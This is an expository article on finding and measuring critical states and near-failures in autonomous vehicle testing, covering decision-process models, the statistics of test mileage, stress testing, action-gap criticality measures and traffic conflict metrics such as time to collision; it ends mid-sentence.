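# Critical states and near-failure analysis in the design and safety testing of autonomous vehicles

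## Driving as a series of decisions close to failure

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck that steers, brakes and accelerates by itself, using sensors to detect the road and software to choose each manoeuvre. Its developers have to show that it will seldom crash before they let it drive among the public. Crashes are rare, so much of the evidence comes from situations just short of one, such as when the car stops a metre from a pedestrian or changes lanes safely only because the driver behind brakes. Engineers call such a situation a critical state. They also use the term for a state in which the vehicle's next action largely decides whether it fails. A state that is critical in one sense is often, but not always, critical in the other. Near-failure analysis means finding these states, measuring how dangerous they are, and using them to predict and prevent crashes.

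### A cut-in as a decision problem

In one example of a highway cut-in, the autonomous vehicle under test, usually called the ego vehicle, drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h). A car from the next lane moves in front of it at 20 m/s (72 km/h), leaving 15 m between the bumpers. The gap shrinks by 5 m every second, so the cars collide after 3 seconds if neither changes speed.

Researchers usually write a situation like this as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions whose outcomes are partly random. The *state* is the list of facts that matter at one moment, here the two speeds, the gap and the lanes. The *action* is what the vehicle does next, such as holding its speed or braking at 4 m/s². A *transition model* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state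 and action, not on how the cars got there. In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020), a simulated car decides every 0.75 seconds. Over one such step of the cut-in, holding speed reduces the gap from 15 m to about 11.3 m. Braking at 4 m/s² leaves a gap of 12.4 m and reduces the closing speed from 5 m/s to 2 m/s. These figures assume that the other driver holds 20 m/s. The driver might not, so the transition model also assigns probability to other gaps and speeds near these values.

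Some states count as *failure states*, usually those in which the ego vehicle has hit something. The vehicle's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In many recent systems, the policy is a neural network trained on data. Designers assign a *reward* to each step so that they can compare policies. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward expected from that state onward, often with later rewards counting for less. The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the expected total if the vehicle takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

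In a simple case, the reward is −1 for entering a failure state, which ends the drive, and 0 for everything else, with late crashes counting as much as early ones. The value of a state is then minus the probability of a crash from that state. If braking in the cut-in ends in a crash once in 1,000 tries and holding speed once in 5, the action values are −0.001 and −0.2. The choice matters because these values differ.

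A vehicle with that reward alone would do best by staying parked, so practical rewards also include progress. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's car has to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within 1,000 m. It earns a point for arriving and loses some whenever any car, including itself, brakes harder than 4 m/s² or drops below 15 m/s. They ran the same task with light and heavy penalties to see how much each degree of caution reduces progress.

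### What the vehicle cannot see, and what it provokes

An MDP assumes that the vehicle knows the state, but on a road it never knows it completely. Radar measures the gap with some error, a parked truck can hide a pedestrian, and no sensor measures whether the driver ahead intends to brake for an exit. For driving, the survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) lists occluded objects and other people's intentions among the main sources of uncertainty. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) includes this uncertainty in the model. The vehicle receives only observations and uses them to compute a *belief*, which is a probability for each state it might be in. Its policy then maps this belief to an action.

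A vehicle can use Bayes' rule to update its estimate of what another driver is doing. Suppose that 1 in 10 drivers who cut in like this brake straight afterwards. The sensors now report a slight loss of speed, which they do 80% of the time when the driver is braking and, because of noise, 10% of the time when the driver is not. The probability of braking rises from 10% to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. The driver is still more likely not to be braking, but few people would want the vehicle to act on that possibility alone. Planning for the average driver has a similar flaw. When Sunberg and Kochenderfer's planner estimated each driver's temperament and then treated the average estimate as certain, it usually reached its lane, but at the expense of safety. Planners that considered the whole range of possible temperaments did better, except when the simulated drivers' traits were so closely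 correlated that observing one revealed the rest.

Other people also react to what the vehicle does. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) treats the surrounding drivers as part of a single vehicle's environment, so the transition model has to include their reactions. A driver who notices the ego vehicle's indicator may widen the gap or close it. Collision avoidance between aircraft is simpler in this respect. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe a model in which the other aircraft's acceleration varies randomly around an average of zero. On a road, changing the vehicle's policy changes how people nearby behave, so records of traffic around the old policy only partly apply to the new one.

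### Why keeping well clear is not an option

Sunberg and Kochenderfer aim to make unsafe states unlikely. They reject the strictest standard of safety, under which no failure state is reachable whatever anyone else does, as unattainable in many cases, since another driver can easily force a collision. Owen, Kochenderfer and colleagues conclude that where failures cannot be eliminated, testers need to know which ones are most likely as well as whether any exist.

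The cut-in shows how small the margin is on an ordinary road. If the other driver stays at 20 m/s, the ego vehicle can match that speed before the cars touch by braking at a little over 0.8 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice. If the other driver brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², the physical limit in Sunberg and Kochenderfer's simulation, that car travels another 25 m, which leaves the ego vehicle 40 m to stop. Braking at the same limit, the ego vehicle needs 39.1 m, so a delay of a twentieth of a second would cause a collision.

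The ego vehicle also has to choose gaps like the one the cut-in forced on it. The "normal" driver in the same simulation prefers to stay 1.5 seconds behind the car in front, which is 37.5 m at 25 m/s. A 5 m car that merges into the middle of that space has about 16 m in front of it and 16 m behind. A routine merge therefore produces roughly the same geometry as the cut-in, except that the ego vehicle is the one cutting in. To keep 1.5 seconds at both ends, it would need an opening of 80 m, and in dense traffic the lane may end before one appears.

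Sunberg and Kochenderfer used a simulation to measure how much caution limits a car's progress toward its target lane. Their most cautious planner treated each driver's temperament as random at every step, so it could never learn that a particular driver was patient. It drove safely, but under no setting did it reach its lane in more than 80% of attempts. A planner that kept track of its uncertainty about each driver typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half, compared with planners that did not. For some planners, a heavier penalty on unsafe acts led to more drives with an unsafe event, probably because the car stayed on the road longer while it waited for a chance to move over. The simulated drivers cannot crash, and danger is measured by hard braking and very low speed. The results therefore support the claim that caution limits progress much better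 than they support any particular crash rate.

### How many miles it takes to wait for crashes

The obvious test is to drive the vehicle and count its crashes. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) puts the rate for average drivers in the United States at about 1.9 crashes per million miles. If a vehicle crashes with probability p in each mile, independently, its probability of driving n miles without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a tester needs a crash-free run long enough that a vehicle with rate p would complete it only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is very nearly 3/p for small p, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a vehicle crashes less often than the average driver would therefore take about 1.6 million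 miles without a crash.

That is feasible, but the test is hard to pass. A vehicle as safe as a human driver would average three crashes over that distance and would pass 5% of the time. A vehicle twice as safe would pass about 22% of the time, and even one with a tenth of the human crash rate would fail about a quarter of the time.

Deaths are far rarer than crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock start from the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same formula, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. That would take 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, a fleet larger than any Kalra and Paddock knew of. Once deaths occur, the tester has to estimate their rate, which takes far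 more miles. Estimating it to within 20%, at 95% confidence, requires (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 observed deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no event during the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) |
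| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

Kalra and Paddock calculated these times for a fleet of 100 cars. A larger fleet would need proportionally less time. With 2,000 cars, 275 million miles would take under eight months, but 8.8 billion would still take 20 years. The human death rate used for comparison would also change over that period, as it did between 1994 and 2013, when it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles.

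All these figures depend on the vehicle staying the same throughout. In a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to a system-safety mailing list, Lorenzo Strigini writes that the inference holds for an unchanging system in an unchanging pattern of use. He thinks the RAND conclusion is right under that condition. But developers keep changing their software, and each change reopens the question, at a cost that Feng and colleagues say slows the whole field. A small fix presumably does not invalidate all the earlier evidence, but the developer has to argue for how much of it still applies, and miles driven by the old version cannot settle that alone.

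### From aircraft to learned policies

Aviation met the same difficulty decades earlier. Mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 led the United States to require large aircraft to carry collision avoidance equipment that works independently of air traffic control. TCAS, the system airlines adopted, projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and uses hand-written rules to tell the pilot to climb or descend. Because collisions were too rare to judge it by, engineers ran it through simulated encounters modelled on radar tracks and counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Katz and colleagues report an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. In such simulations, TCAS cuts the risk of collision about 8-fold when one aircraft carries it, and about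 62-fold when both do and the pilots follow its advice.

As traffic grew, the hand-written rules produced too many needless alerts, and even a small correction could change the collision risk in ways that took extensive analysis to find. The successor, ACAS X, is based on an MDP that assigns a large penalty to a collision and a small one to each alert. A computer works backwards from the moment of collision to fill in a table with the expected penalty for each possible advisory in every state. Tuning still took 15 months of alternating tests and adjustments. The new design did not eliminate close passes, and Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues accept in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* that near mid-air collisions will never fall to zero, because sensors are noisy, pilots respond late and nobody would tolerate a system that alerts constantly.

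Lee and colleagues wanted to know how the remaining near-collisions happen. Earlier stress tests of TCAS had varied a handful of parameters in head-on encounters. Lee and colleagues instead used a learning algorithm to search the simulator of an ACAS X prototype for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near-collision. They named the method adaptive stress testing (AST), and other researchers have since applied it to autonomous driving. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, now covers failure analysis for autonomous systems in general, including those in finance and healthcare.

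The term "critical state", as applied to learned driving policies, came from a separate concern about trust. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) argue in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* that people don't need to inspect what a neural network would do in every possible state, which would be impossible, because the choice of action strongly affects the outcome in only some states. They called these states critical. On an empty highway, it hardly matters whether the car speeds up slightly or drifts a little to the left, but when the vehicle directly ahead brakes hard, the car must slow at once. They proposed showing critical states to people who must decide whether to ride.

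Katherine Driggs-Campbell brought the two lines together. In a 2018 talk, when she was a researcher at Stanford, she began with the observation that people defy the behaviour robot designers expect of them, then turned to the validation of stochastic systems. Her 2021 keynote to a workshop on machine learning for driving was titled *Fantastic Failures and Where to Find Them*. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) built critical states into the stress-testing search itself, on a simulated three-lane highway, so that the search would favour failures preceded by more dangerous driving. The 2018 definition of critical states helped only a little, because it relies on differences between the available actions. It picks out a car at a safe following distance with neighbours on both sides, which has one good action but is in no danger.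 It can also miss a car about to hit something, since all of that car's actions may be equally bad. Du and Driggs-Campbell instead had people label the dangerous states and trained a classifier on the labels.

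## States in which the choice of action matters most

People considering a ride in an autonomous vehicle usually hear a summary of its record, such as a million miles without an accident. They cannot learn from that figure which situations the vehicle still handles badly. Huang and colleagues wanted to show people critical states instead, so they proposed two tests for identifying them that a computer could apply to any state.

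### Two tests for a critical state

One test measures how random the policy's choice of action is. Many learned policies give each action a probability instead of picking one outright. The *entropy* of the choice is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of an action, summed over all actions. With five actions, the entropy ranges from 0, if the policy always takes the same one, to ln 5 ≈ 1.61, if it takes each equally often. A state is critical by this test if the entropy is below a chosen threshold, because a policy that nearly always takes one action has presumably learned that the alternatives are worse.

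This reasoning fails for a policy that never acts at random. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible. If holding speed on an empty road earns slightly more reward than speeding up, the best policy always holds speed. Its entropy is then zero even on the empty road, so every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. Training maximises the expected sum of γᵗ(R + αH) over all time steps t, where R is the reward at that step, H is the policy's entropy, γ discounts later steps and α sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the expected discounted reward after taking that action, including future bonuses. It acts almost at random when the actions are about equally good,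 and it nearly always takes the best action when the others are much worse.

The other test uses the action values directly. A state is critical if

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t,

where the maximum and the mean run over all actions a, and t is again a threshold. The left-hand side is the *action gap*. It equals the expected cost of choosing at random for one step instead of taking the best action.

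Huang and colleagues found the action gap more reliable in practice than entropy, because a policy can get the randomness bonus without behaving randomly. They give action clipping as an example. Suppose a simulator treats every steering command beyond full lock as full lock. A policy that has to turn hard left can spread its commands over a range beyond that limit, and the car makes the same turn each time. The entropy is high, so the entropy test misses a state in which steering right would cause a crash, but the action values for left and right still differ.

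Entropy has a further ambiguity. *CARL* (2025), a training method for software agents that work through many steps, applies the opposite rule and treats high-entropy states as critical because several options look plausible there and the best is hard to identify. Both rules can make sense, since a policy may spread its choices because nothing is at stake or because it has not learned which option is right, and entropy does not distinguish between the two.

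### Three states, five actions

Suppose a crash is worth −100 and smaller losses stand for discomfort or lost progress. The table gives made-up action values for three states and the entropy an ideal maximum-entropy policy would have in each if α were 10.

| | Empty road | Car ahead brakes hard | Collision already certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Speed up | −1 | −100 | −100 |
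| Brake | −1 | 0 | −100 |
| Change lane left | −1 | −60 | −100 |
| Change lane right | −2 | −90 | −100 |
| Mean | −1 | −70 | −100 |
| **Action gap** | **1** | **70** | **0** |
| Entropy | 1.61 | 0.02 | 1.61 |

Any gap threshold between 1 and 70 picks out the middle state alone, and so does any entropy threshold between 0.02 and 1.6.

The cut-in falls between the first two columns. Braking there ended in a crash once in 1,000 tries and holding speed once in 5, so their values on this scale are −0.1 and −20. With only those two actions, the gap is about 10. If the designer also lets the vehicle speed up, and doing so ends in a crash half the time, the gap rises to about 23, even though the traffic situation is the same. A threshold that suits one vehicle may therefore be wrong for another with different available actions. *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental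 Simulations* (2024), which uses the idea of critical states to examine learned climate policies, calls the threshold arbitrary and plots the whole range of scores instead.

A related measure is the difference between the values of the best and worst actions in a state. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes its use in HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that summarises an agent's behaviour as short clips around its most important states. Adding a mediocre action doesn't change this measure, but a single absurd action is enough to make it large.

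All these measures also depend on how often the vehicle chooses an action, since Q(s, a) assumes that the policy takes over again after one step. If the other driver in the cut-in stays at 20 m/s, holding speed for one 0.75-second step raises the braking the ego vehicle needs from 0.83 to 1.11 m/s², which hardly matters. Almost all the loss in value from holding speed comes from the chance that the other driver brakes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes an attempt to show people what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, using states picked by differences in action value. The agents returned to their original path after one deviating action, so the two versions looked almost identical. The paper adds that this depends on the task. On a highway, some single actions, such as turning into a neighbouring car, cannot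 be undone.

### What people learn from critical states

Huang and colleagues ran two user studies with participants recruited online. In the first, 72 people judged policies for Pong, a video game in which a paddle must return a ball. The critical states in Pong are those in which the ball has almost reached the paddle. Five groups each saw a small set of states presented as critical, with the policy's action in each state. One set was correct, and the other four each had a single fault: a wrong action, a missing critical state, or an added harmless state (in a mild and a stronger version). A sixth group was told only that the policy wins 95% of the time. The researchers made the sets by hand to study one fault at a time.

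Everyone then rated the policy and said, for six game states, whether they would take control from it. People who saw a wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help than people who saw the correct set (p < 0.0001 for each rating). They were also more likely to take control in two of the six states (p < 0.01 and p = 0.05). A missing critical state or a harmless extra one did not significantly change the ratings. People in those groups took control somewhat more often in the two truly critical states, but not significantly so (p = 0.11). Almost half of the people who had seen the correct set took control in a critical state, even though they had watched the policy handle a similar one.

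With an average of 12 people per group, the study could detect only large effects, so it does not show that people ignore missing states. The weak response is still worrying for driving. A car that does not treat stopping at a red light as critical has a worse fault than one that brakes too early, but nothing on its list of critical states looks wrong, so the viewer has to notice what is missing. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the user to do this.

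In the second study, sixty people judged two real policies that steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway. Policy A had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once per 700 time steps, while Policy B had trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed once per 640. A tester who only counted crashes would need roughly 2,000 crashes from each policy to tell them apart reliably, yet B failed in a few simple traffic situations that A had learned to handle.

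The researchers ran each policy for 10,000 steps, took the 10% most critical states, sorted them into ten clusters by similarity and kept the most critical state from each cluster. One group of 20 people saw these ten states for each policy. A second group watched each policy drive for one minute, and a third saw how each policy acted in randomly chosen states.

People who had seen critical states said they would take control from policy B more readily than from policy A in seven test states that were also critical (p = 0.001). The other two groups made no significant distinction. The ratings gave weaker evidence. The first group tended to trust A more, but not significantly. Their ratings of A and B differed significantly only on how far they agreed with the policy about which states were critical (p = 0.01).

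The same people were also less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy, including the worse one. Huang and colleagues count this as a gain in trust, but both policies crashed often. Some of those crashes were inevitable because the car could steer but not brake, but it is not obvious that people should have been more willing to leave B in control. The experiment gives decent evidence that critical states help people compare two policies, but much less evidence on whether people can judge if one policy is safe enough to ride with. Huang and colleagues also leave open how to interpret a policy that performs well although its critical states look wrong. They suspect it will fail in situations outside its training.

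Critical states have since become one of several ways to summarise a policy, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists them alongside HIGHLIGHTS-style clips. Methods that pick key states leave out what the viewer already believes about the agent's goals, but a method in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) uses those beliefs to choose examples. This might help with missing states, since a viewer who wrongly assumes that the car stops for every pedestrian could be shown the case where it does not.

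### A safe car with a large gap, a doomed car with none

Du and Driggs-Campbell objected that the action gap flags some safe states and misses some dangerous ones. In one of their examples, a car has neighbours on both sides and is a safe distance behind the car in front. Suppose holding speed is worth 0, braking is worth −1, and speeding up or changing lanes in either direction is worth −100 because it ends in a collision. The action gap is then 60, nearly as large as when the car ahead brakes hard, although the vehicle only has to hold its speed.

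The action gap measures how bad a mistake would be, not how likely the policy is to make it. A passenger may well want to see the case of the boxed-in car, to be sure that it won't steer into the car beside it, but a tester searching for crashes would mostly waste time on that case.

The gap also fails to measure danger that no action can remove, as the last column of the table shows. If the driver who cut in brakes to a stop, the ego vehicle has less than a metre to spare. Unless it can swerve, only full braking avoids a collision at that instant, and the gap is large. A twentieth of a second later, every action ends in a collision and the gap is zero. A search that rewards large gaps therefore gives no reward for reaching the second state, which is more dangerous. The gap would not fall to zero if the designer penalised faster impacts more heavily, because braking would still be worth more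 than holding speed.

Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, propose a measure that would treat the boxed-in car differently. They consider only small errors around the action that an expert took, and define the criticality of a state as

C(s) = max Q̄(s, a + δ) − Q̄(s, a).

Here a is the expert's action, δ is any error up to a fixed size, and Q̄ is an estimate that rises as failure becomes more likely. A second network is trained to find the most damaging δ. The boxed-in car would score low because a slight steering error leaves it in its lane. The gap, by contrast, counts a full lane change that no competent policy would make. A collision that is already certain would still score zero.

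The researchers tested the new measure on robot arms, so its value for driving is unproven. In one task the robot has to pick up a hammer, and the new measure peaked as the gripper lined up with the handle, when a small error would spoil the grasp. The action gap did not flag that phase and peaked later, while the robot was in contact with objects. The researchers then used each measure to choose which demonstration states to emphasize in training. Over four simulated tasks, robots succeeded in 61.5% of attempts with the new measure, 46.0% with the action gap and 48.5% when training treated all states alike. With 100 attempts per task, chance could explain why the action gap did slightly worse than equal treatment, but it is unlikely to explain the new measure's 13-point lead over equal treatment.

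### When the action values are wrong

The action gap means little if the action values are wrong. A neural network learns these values from the states the vehicle met in training, which include few near-crashes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that such a network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still give values that are wrong by any amount elsewhere. If no pedestrian ever crossed outside a crosswalk in training, the network may give all actions nearly the same value when one does, so the gap is close to zero even though braking is essential. Huang and colleagues can treat the absence of this state from the critical states shown to a viewer as a warning, but an automated test has no viewer to notice it.

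Errors can also make the gap too large. Suppose that five actions are worth the same and the network's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will exceed the mean of the five by about 11.6 on average, more than the true gap of 10 in the two-action cut-in. An error that shifts every estimate by the same amount does not affect the gap, because it cancels in the subtraction. *ADDQ* (2025) likewise notes that overestimates mislead an agent choosing between actions only when they differ from one action to another.

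One way to check the network's values is to simulate mistakes. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) defines the "true criticality" of a moment as the expected loss of reward if random actions replace the policy's next n actions. The paper estimates this loss by saving the simulation at that moment and running it forward many times. When n is 1 and the policy takes the best action, the loss equals the action gap, but it is obtained without relying on the network's estimates. A larger n covers sustained mistakes, which a one-step measure leaves out.

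Grushin and colleagues compared true criticality with quick estimates from the policy itself in two Atari games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. Each estimate was the difference between the best and worst actions, in value or in log probability, so the results bear only indirectly on the action gap. The estimates matched true criticality only loosely, and many moments with high estimates had a true criticality near zero. In Pong, the estimates were too low in some situations even for an agent that won almost every point.

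They then made the poor estimates usable as warnings by calculating, with 95% confidence, how many random actions each estimate allows before the expected loss passes a set limit. For one Beamrider agent, 47% of the moments just before it lost were among the 5% estimated to be most critical, compared with 22% for another agent. A supervisor who watched only the most critical 5% would have missed more than half of the losses even for the first agent.

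Simulating mistakes also has a flaw, because it compares random actions with the policy's choice. If the policy is about to make a fatal error, random actions may do no worse, so the true criticality is low. Grushin and colleagues recognise this and observe that the quick estimate is typically still high at such moments. They considered measuring losses against an ideal policy instead, but judged this impractical because finding one can be intractable.

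### Ranking states without the policy's values

In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) use an MDP of the environment, not the policy's values, to measure how important each state is. For every state and action, they compute the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve after that action. A state's importance is the difference between the probabilities for its best and worst actions. A tester then checks what the policy does in the most important states, deletes from the model the actions the policy did not choose there, and recomputes the probabilities.

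This procedure handles both of Du and Driggs-Campbell's cases. The boxed-in car still ranks high, but the tester needs only one query to see that the policy holds its speed, and can then move on. A state in which a collision is unavoidable gets a ranking of zero, as with the action gap, but the method records it separately as one in which even the safest actions fail. If the tester finds that the policy's choice in some state is unsafe, the states leading to that state rise in the next ranking, so the tester works backwards from the hazard.

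In a small grid world with lava and slippery tiles, Pranger and colleagues queried a policy in 33 of 196 states and could then prove that 145 states were safe under it and 51 were not. Without ranking the states, they had to query the policy in almost all of them. They also used a model with 25,517 states to check drone controllers that other researchers had designed to be safe. At the two highest wind settings, they found 15 and 775 states in which the controller acted unsafely although a safe action existed.

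The proofs hold only for the model, which must be finite and give the probability of every outcome. In the largest example, a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, testing covered a fifth of each group of similar states, which saves work but can miss unsafe behaviour. A traffic model would need 10²⁴ states if each of eight nearby cars could have any of 1,000 combinations of position and speed. It would also need the probability that each driver brakes, yields or changes lanes, so errors about how people drive would replace errors in the policy's values.

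Developers can also score states by physical or social signs of danger, without action values or a complete model of the traffic. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) does this for a driving planner that learns from recorded data. It gives each moment five scores, including scores for sudden changes in acceleration or turning, closeness to the road edge, and how crowded the scene is. It combines them in a weighted sum, and the researchers had to tune the weights themselves.

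## Measuring how close a state is to a crash

Traffic engineers laid the foundations for physical measures of danger in the 1970s so that they could study road safety without waiting for accidents. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2021) reviews 43 such measures and their suitability for automated vehicles. Many need only positions and speeds, so a tester can apply them without knowing the vehicle's policy. Their main weakness is that they leave the policy out, although the same gap is more dangerous if the policy tends to brake late.

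### Time to collision and required deceleration

The *time to collision* is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, assuming neither vehicle changes speed. In the cut-in, it is 3 seconds.

A car doing 25 m/s towards a stationary queue 75 m ahead also has 3 seconds, but it has five times as much speed to lose. The *required deceleration*, which engineers abbreviate to DRAC (deceleration rate to avoid a crash), takes account of this. Braking at a constant rate a removes a closing speed v over a distance of v²/2a. Setting that distance equal to the gap d gives

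a = v² / 2d.

The cut-in requires a deceleration of 25/30 = 0.83 m/s², and the queue requires 4.2 m/s². The cut-in is mild by both measures. If the ego vehicle does nothing until the gap is 1.5 m, the time to collision falls to 0.3 seconds and the required deceleration rises to 8.3 m/s². *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) takes 7 m/s² as the peak braking of the self-driving truck tested. Braking could therefore no longer prevent a collision for that truck, or for a car with a limit of 8 m/s².

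That limit depends on the brakes and the road surface, so a measure called the crash potential index treats it as random. If the limit averaged 8 m/s² with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², a required deceleration of 8.3 m/s² would have about a 63% chance of exceeding it. The index averages this probability over the whole encounter.

Time to collision and required deceleration don't measure how severe the crash would be. Westhofen and colleagues cite a formula for the probability that a two-car collision kills someone, which is roughly (Δv/31.74)⁴, where Δv is a car's change of speed in the impact, in m/s. For cars of equal mass, Δv is half the closing speed. If nobody braked, the probability would be about 0.004% in the cut-in and 2.4% at the queue, although the time to collision is the same in both cases.

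Small changes in the inputs can also change both measures a great deal. Suppose the driver who cut in is already braking gently, at 2 m/s². The required deceleration is then 2.83 m/s², and the cars would touch after 2.1 seconds instead of 3. Sensor error matters most at short range. Warner and colleagues allow for an error with a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2% of the distance. An error of one standard deviation shifts the time to collision by about a quarter of a second at 15 m, but at 1.5 m it could put the required deceleration anywhere from 5 to 27 m/s².

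More seriously, time to collision and required deceleration fail to flag vehicles that are close together but not getting closer. If the ego vehicle brakes at 1.25 m/s² in the cut-in, it reaches the other car's speed with 5 m left between them. The time to collision is then infinite and the required deceleration is zero, although few drivers would want to stay 5 m behind another car at 72 km/h. *Time headway*, the gap divided by the follower's speed, still gives a warning, and several countries use it to set fines for following too closely.

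| | Cut-in, 15 m gap | Same speeds, 1.5 m gap | Both at 20 m/s, 5 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 3 s | 0.3 s | infinite |
| Required deceleration | 0.83 m/s² | 8.3 m/s² | 0 |
| Time headway | 0.6 s | 0.06 s | 0.25 s |

*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) analysed 745,540 moments in which one vehicle was following another on an expressway in Nanjing. In 51% of them the follower was no faster than the leader, so time to collision and required deceleration did not indicate any risk.

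### Vehicles on crossing paths

At an intersection, time to collision often fails for another reason. It is finite only if the two vehicles are predicted to be in the same place at the same moment, and the predicted positions usually just miss each other. Two cars about to pass within a metre of each other can therefore have an infinite time to collision. Westhofen and colleagues add that a slight turn by one car can change related measures from a few seconds to infinity, although the danger is almost the same.

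*Post-encroachment time* is the time between one vehicle leaving the area where two vehicles' paths cross and the other entering it. If a car turning left clears the area 2.0 seconds into a recording and the ego vehicle arrives at 2.8 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Researchers have used it widely to analyse traffic data because it requires only the two recorded times and no prediction.

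Post-encroachment time can be measured only after the encounter is over, which is too late for the vehicle to act on it. It also doesn't reflect the effort needed to keep the vehicles apart. If the ego vehicle brakes as hard as it can to let the other car clear, it arrives later and the encounter looks milder. A predictive version estimates both arrival times from the vehicles' present motion, so it can be used on board, but it again assumes that neither vehicle changes speed.

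### Where to draw the line

To count near misses, a tester has to choose a threshold. Laughter lists three from earlier research on time to collision: 1.25 seconds for weaving traffic, 1.5 seconds for predicting conflicts in real time, and 4 seconds for a measure that adds up exposure over a whole encounter. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, these correspond to gaps of 6.25, 7.5 and 20 m, so the cut-in at 15 m is dangerous by the 4-second threshold but not by the other two. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) uses the term "near-crash" only when the minimum of a generalised version of time to collision is half a second or less.

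Westhofen and colleagues attribute such differences to purpose. Their main example is *time to brake*, the longest a vehicle can wait and still avoid a collision by braking fully. In the cut-in, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 1.56 m to lose its 5 m/s of closing speed, so it can wait 2.7 seconds. Some researchers set the danger threshold at 1 second because a human driver needs about that long to react. Others observed that study participants considered 0.6 seconds critical. A third group used 0.4 seconds to decide whether braking was still a usable emergency manoeuvre. That value may suit an emergency system, but anyone using it to search a large set of recordings would probably miss many dangerous events.

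A threshold's *sensitivity* is the share of dangerous moments that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless moments that it doesn't flag. Suppose that 100 of a million recorded moments are dangerous and that a threshold has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It flags 95 dangerous moments and 9,999 harmless ones. An engineer looking for test cases might accept this, since about 10,000 moments are far easier to review than a million. The same threshold would be intolerable in a car that braked hard at every flagged moment, because nearly all of the braking would be unnecessary.

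Calculating either rate requires an independent record of which situations were truly dangerous, and such records seldom exist. Westhofen and colleagues found no published evidence on the properties of many measures and relied on their own expert judgement. They also warn against applying thresholds set for human drivers to automated vehicles. An automated vehicle may be able to steer clear at the last moment when a human driver would only brake, so it may not be in a critical state when a human driver would be.

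Warner and colleagues applied one threshold to each measure in 300 simulated cut-ins in which noise distorted the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. The time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds in 19 runs. Nine ended in a collision, and the researchers counted the other ten as near misses. Time to collision crossed this threshold an average of 2.24 seconds before impact, compared with 0.23 seconds for a required deceleration of 7 m/s². Time to collision therefore gave a useful warning, but required deceleration usually reached its threshold too late to prevent the collision.

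They classed four of the nine collisions as unavoidable because the required deceleration had exceeded 7 m/s², and attributed the other five to the planner. That division is doubtful. At a steady closing speed, the required deceleration grows without limit as the gap shrinks to nothing, so every rear-end collision passes 7 m/s² just before contact. A simulation may fail to record this if its time steps are too long or if the vehicles touch side to side. Exceeding the threshold also does not show that the planner was blameless, since braking far too late can itself make a collision unavoidable.

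### The probability of failure from a state

A tester who wants to know how likely a crash is, and not just how near, can calculate the failure probability of each state. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, define it by a recursion. Write v(s) for the probability that the vehicle fails after being in state s:

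- v(s) = 1 if s is a failure state.
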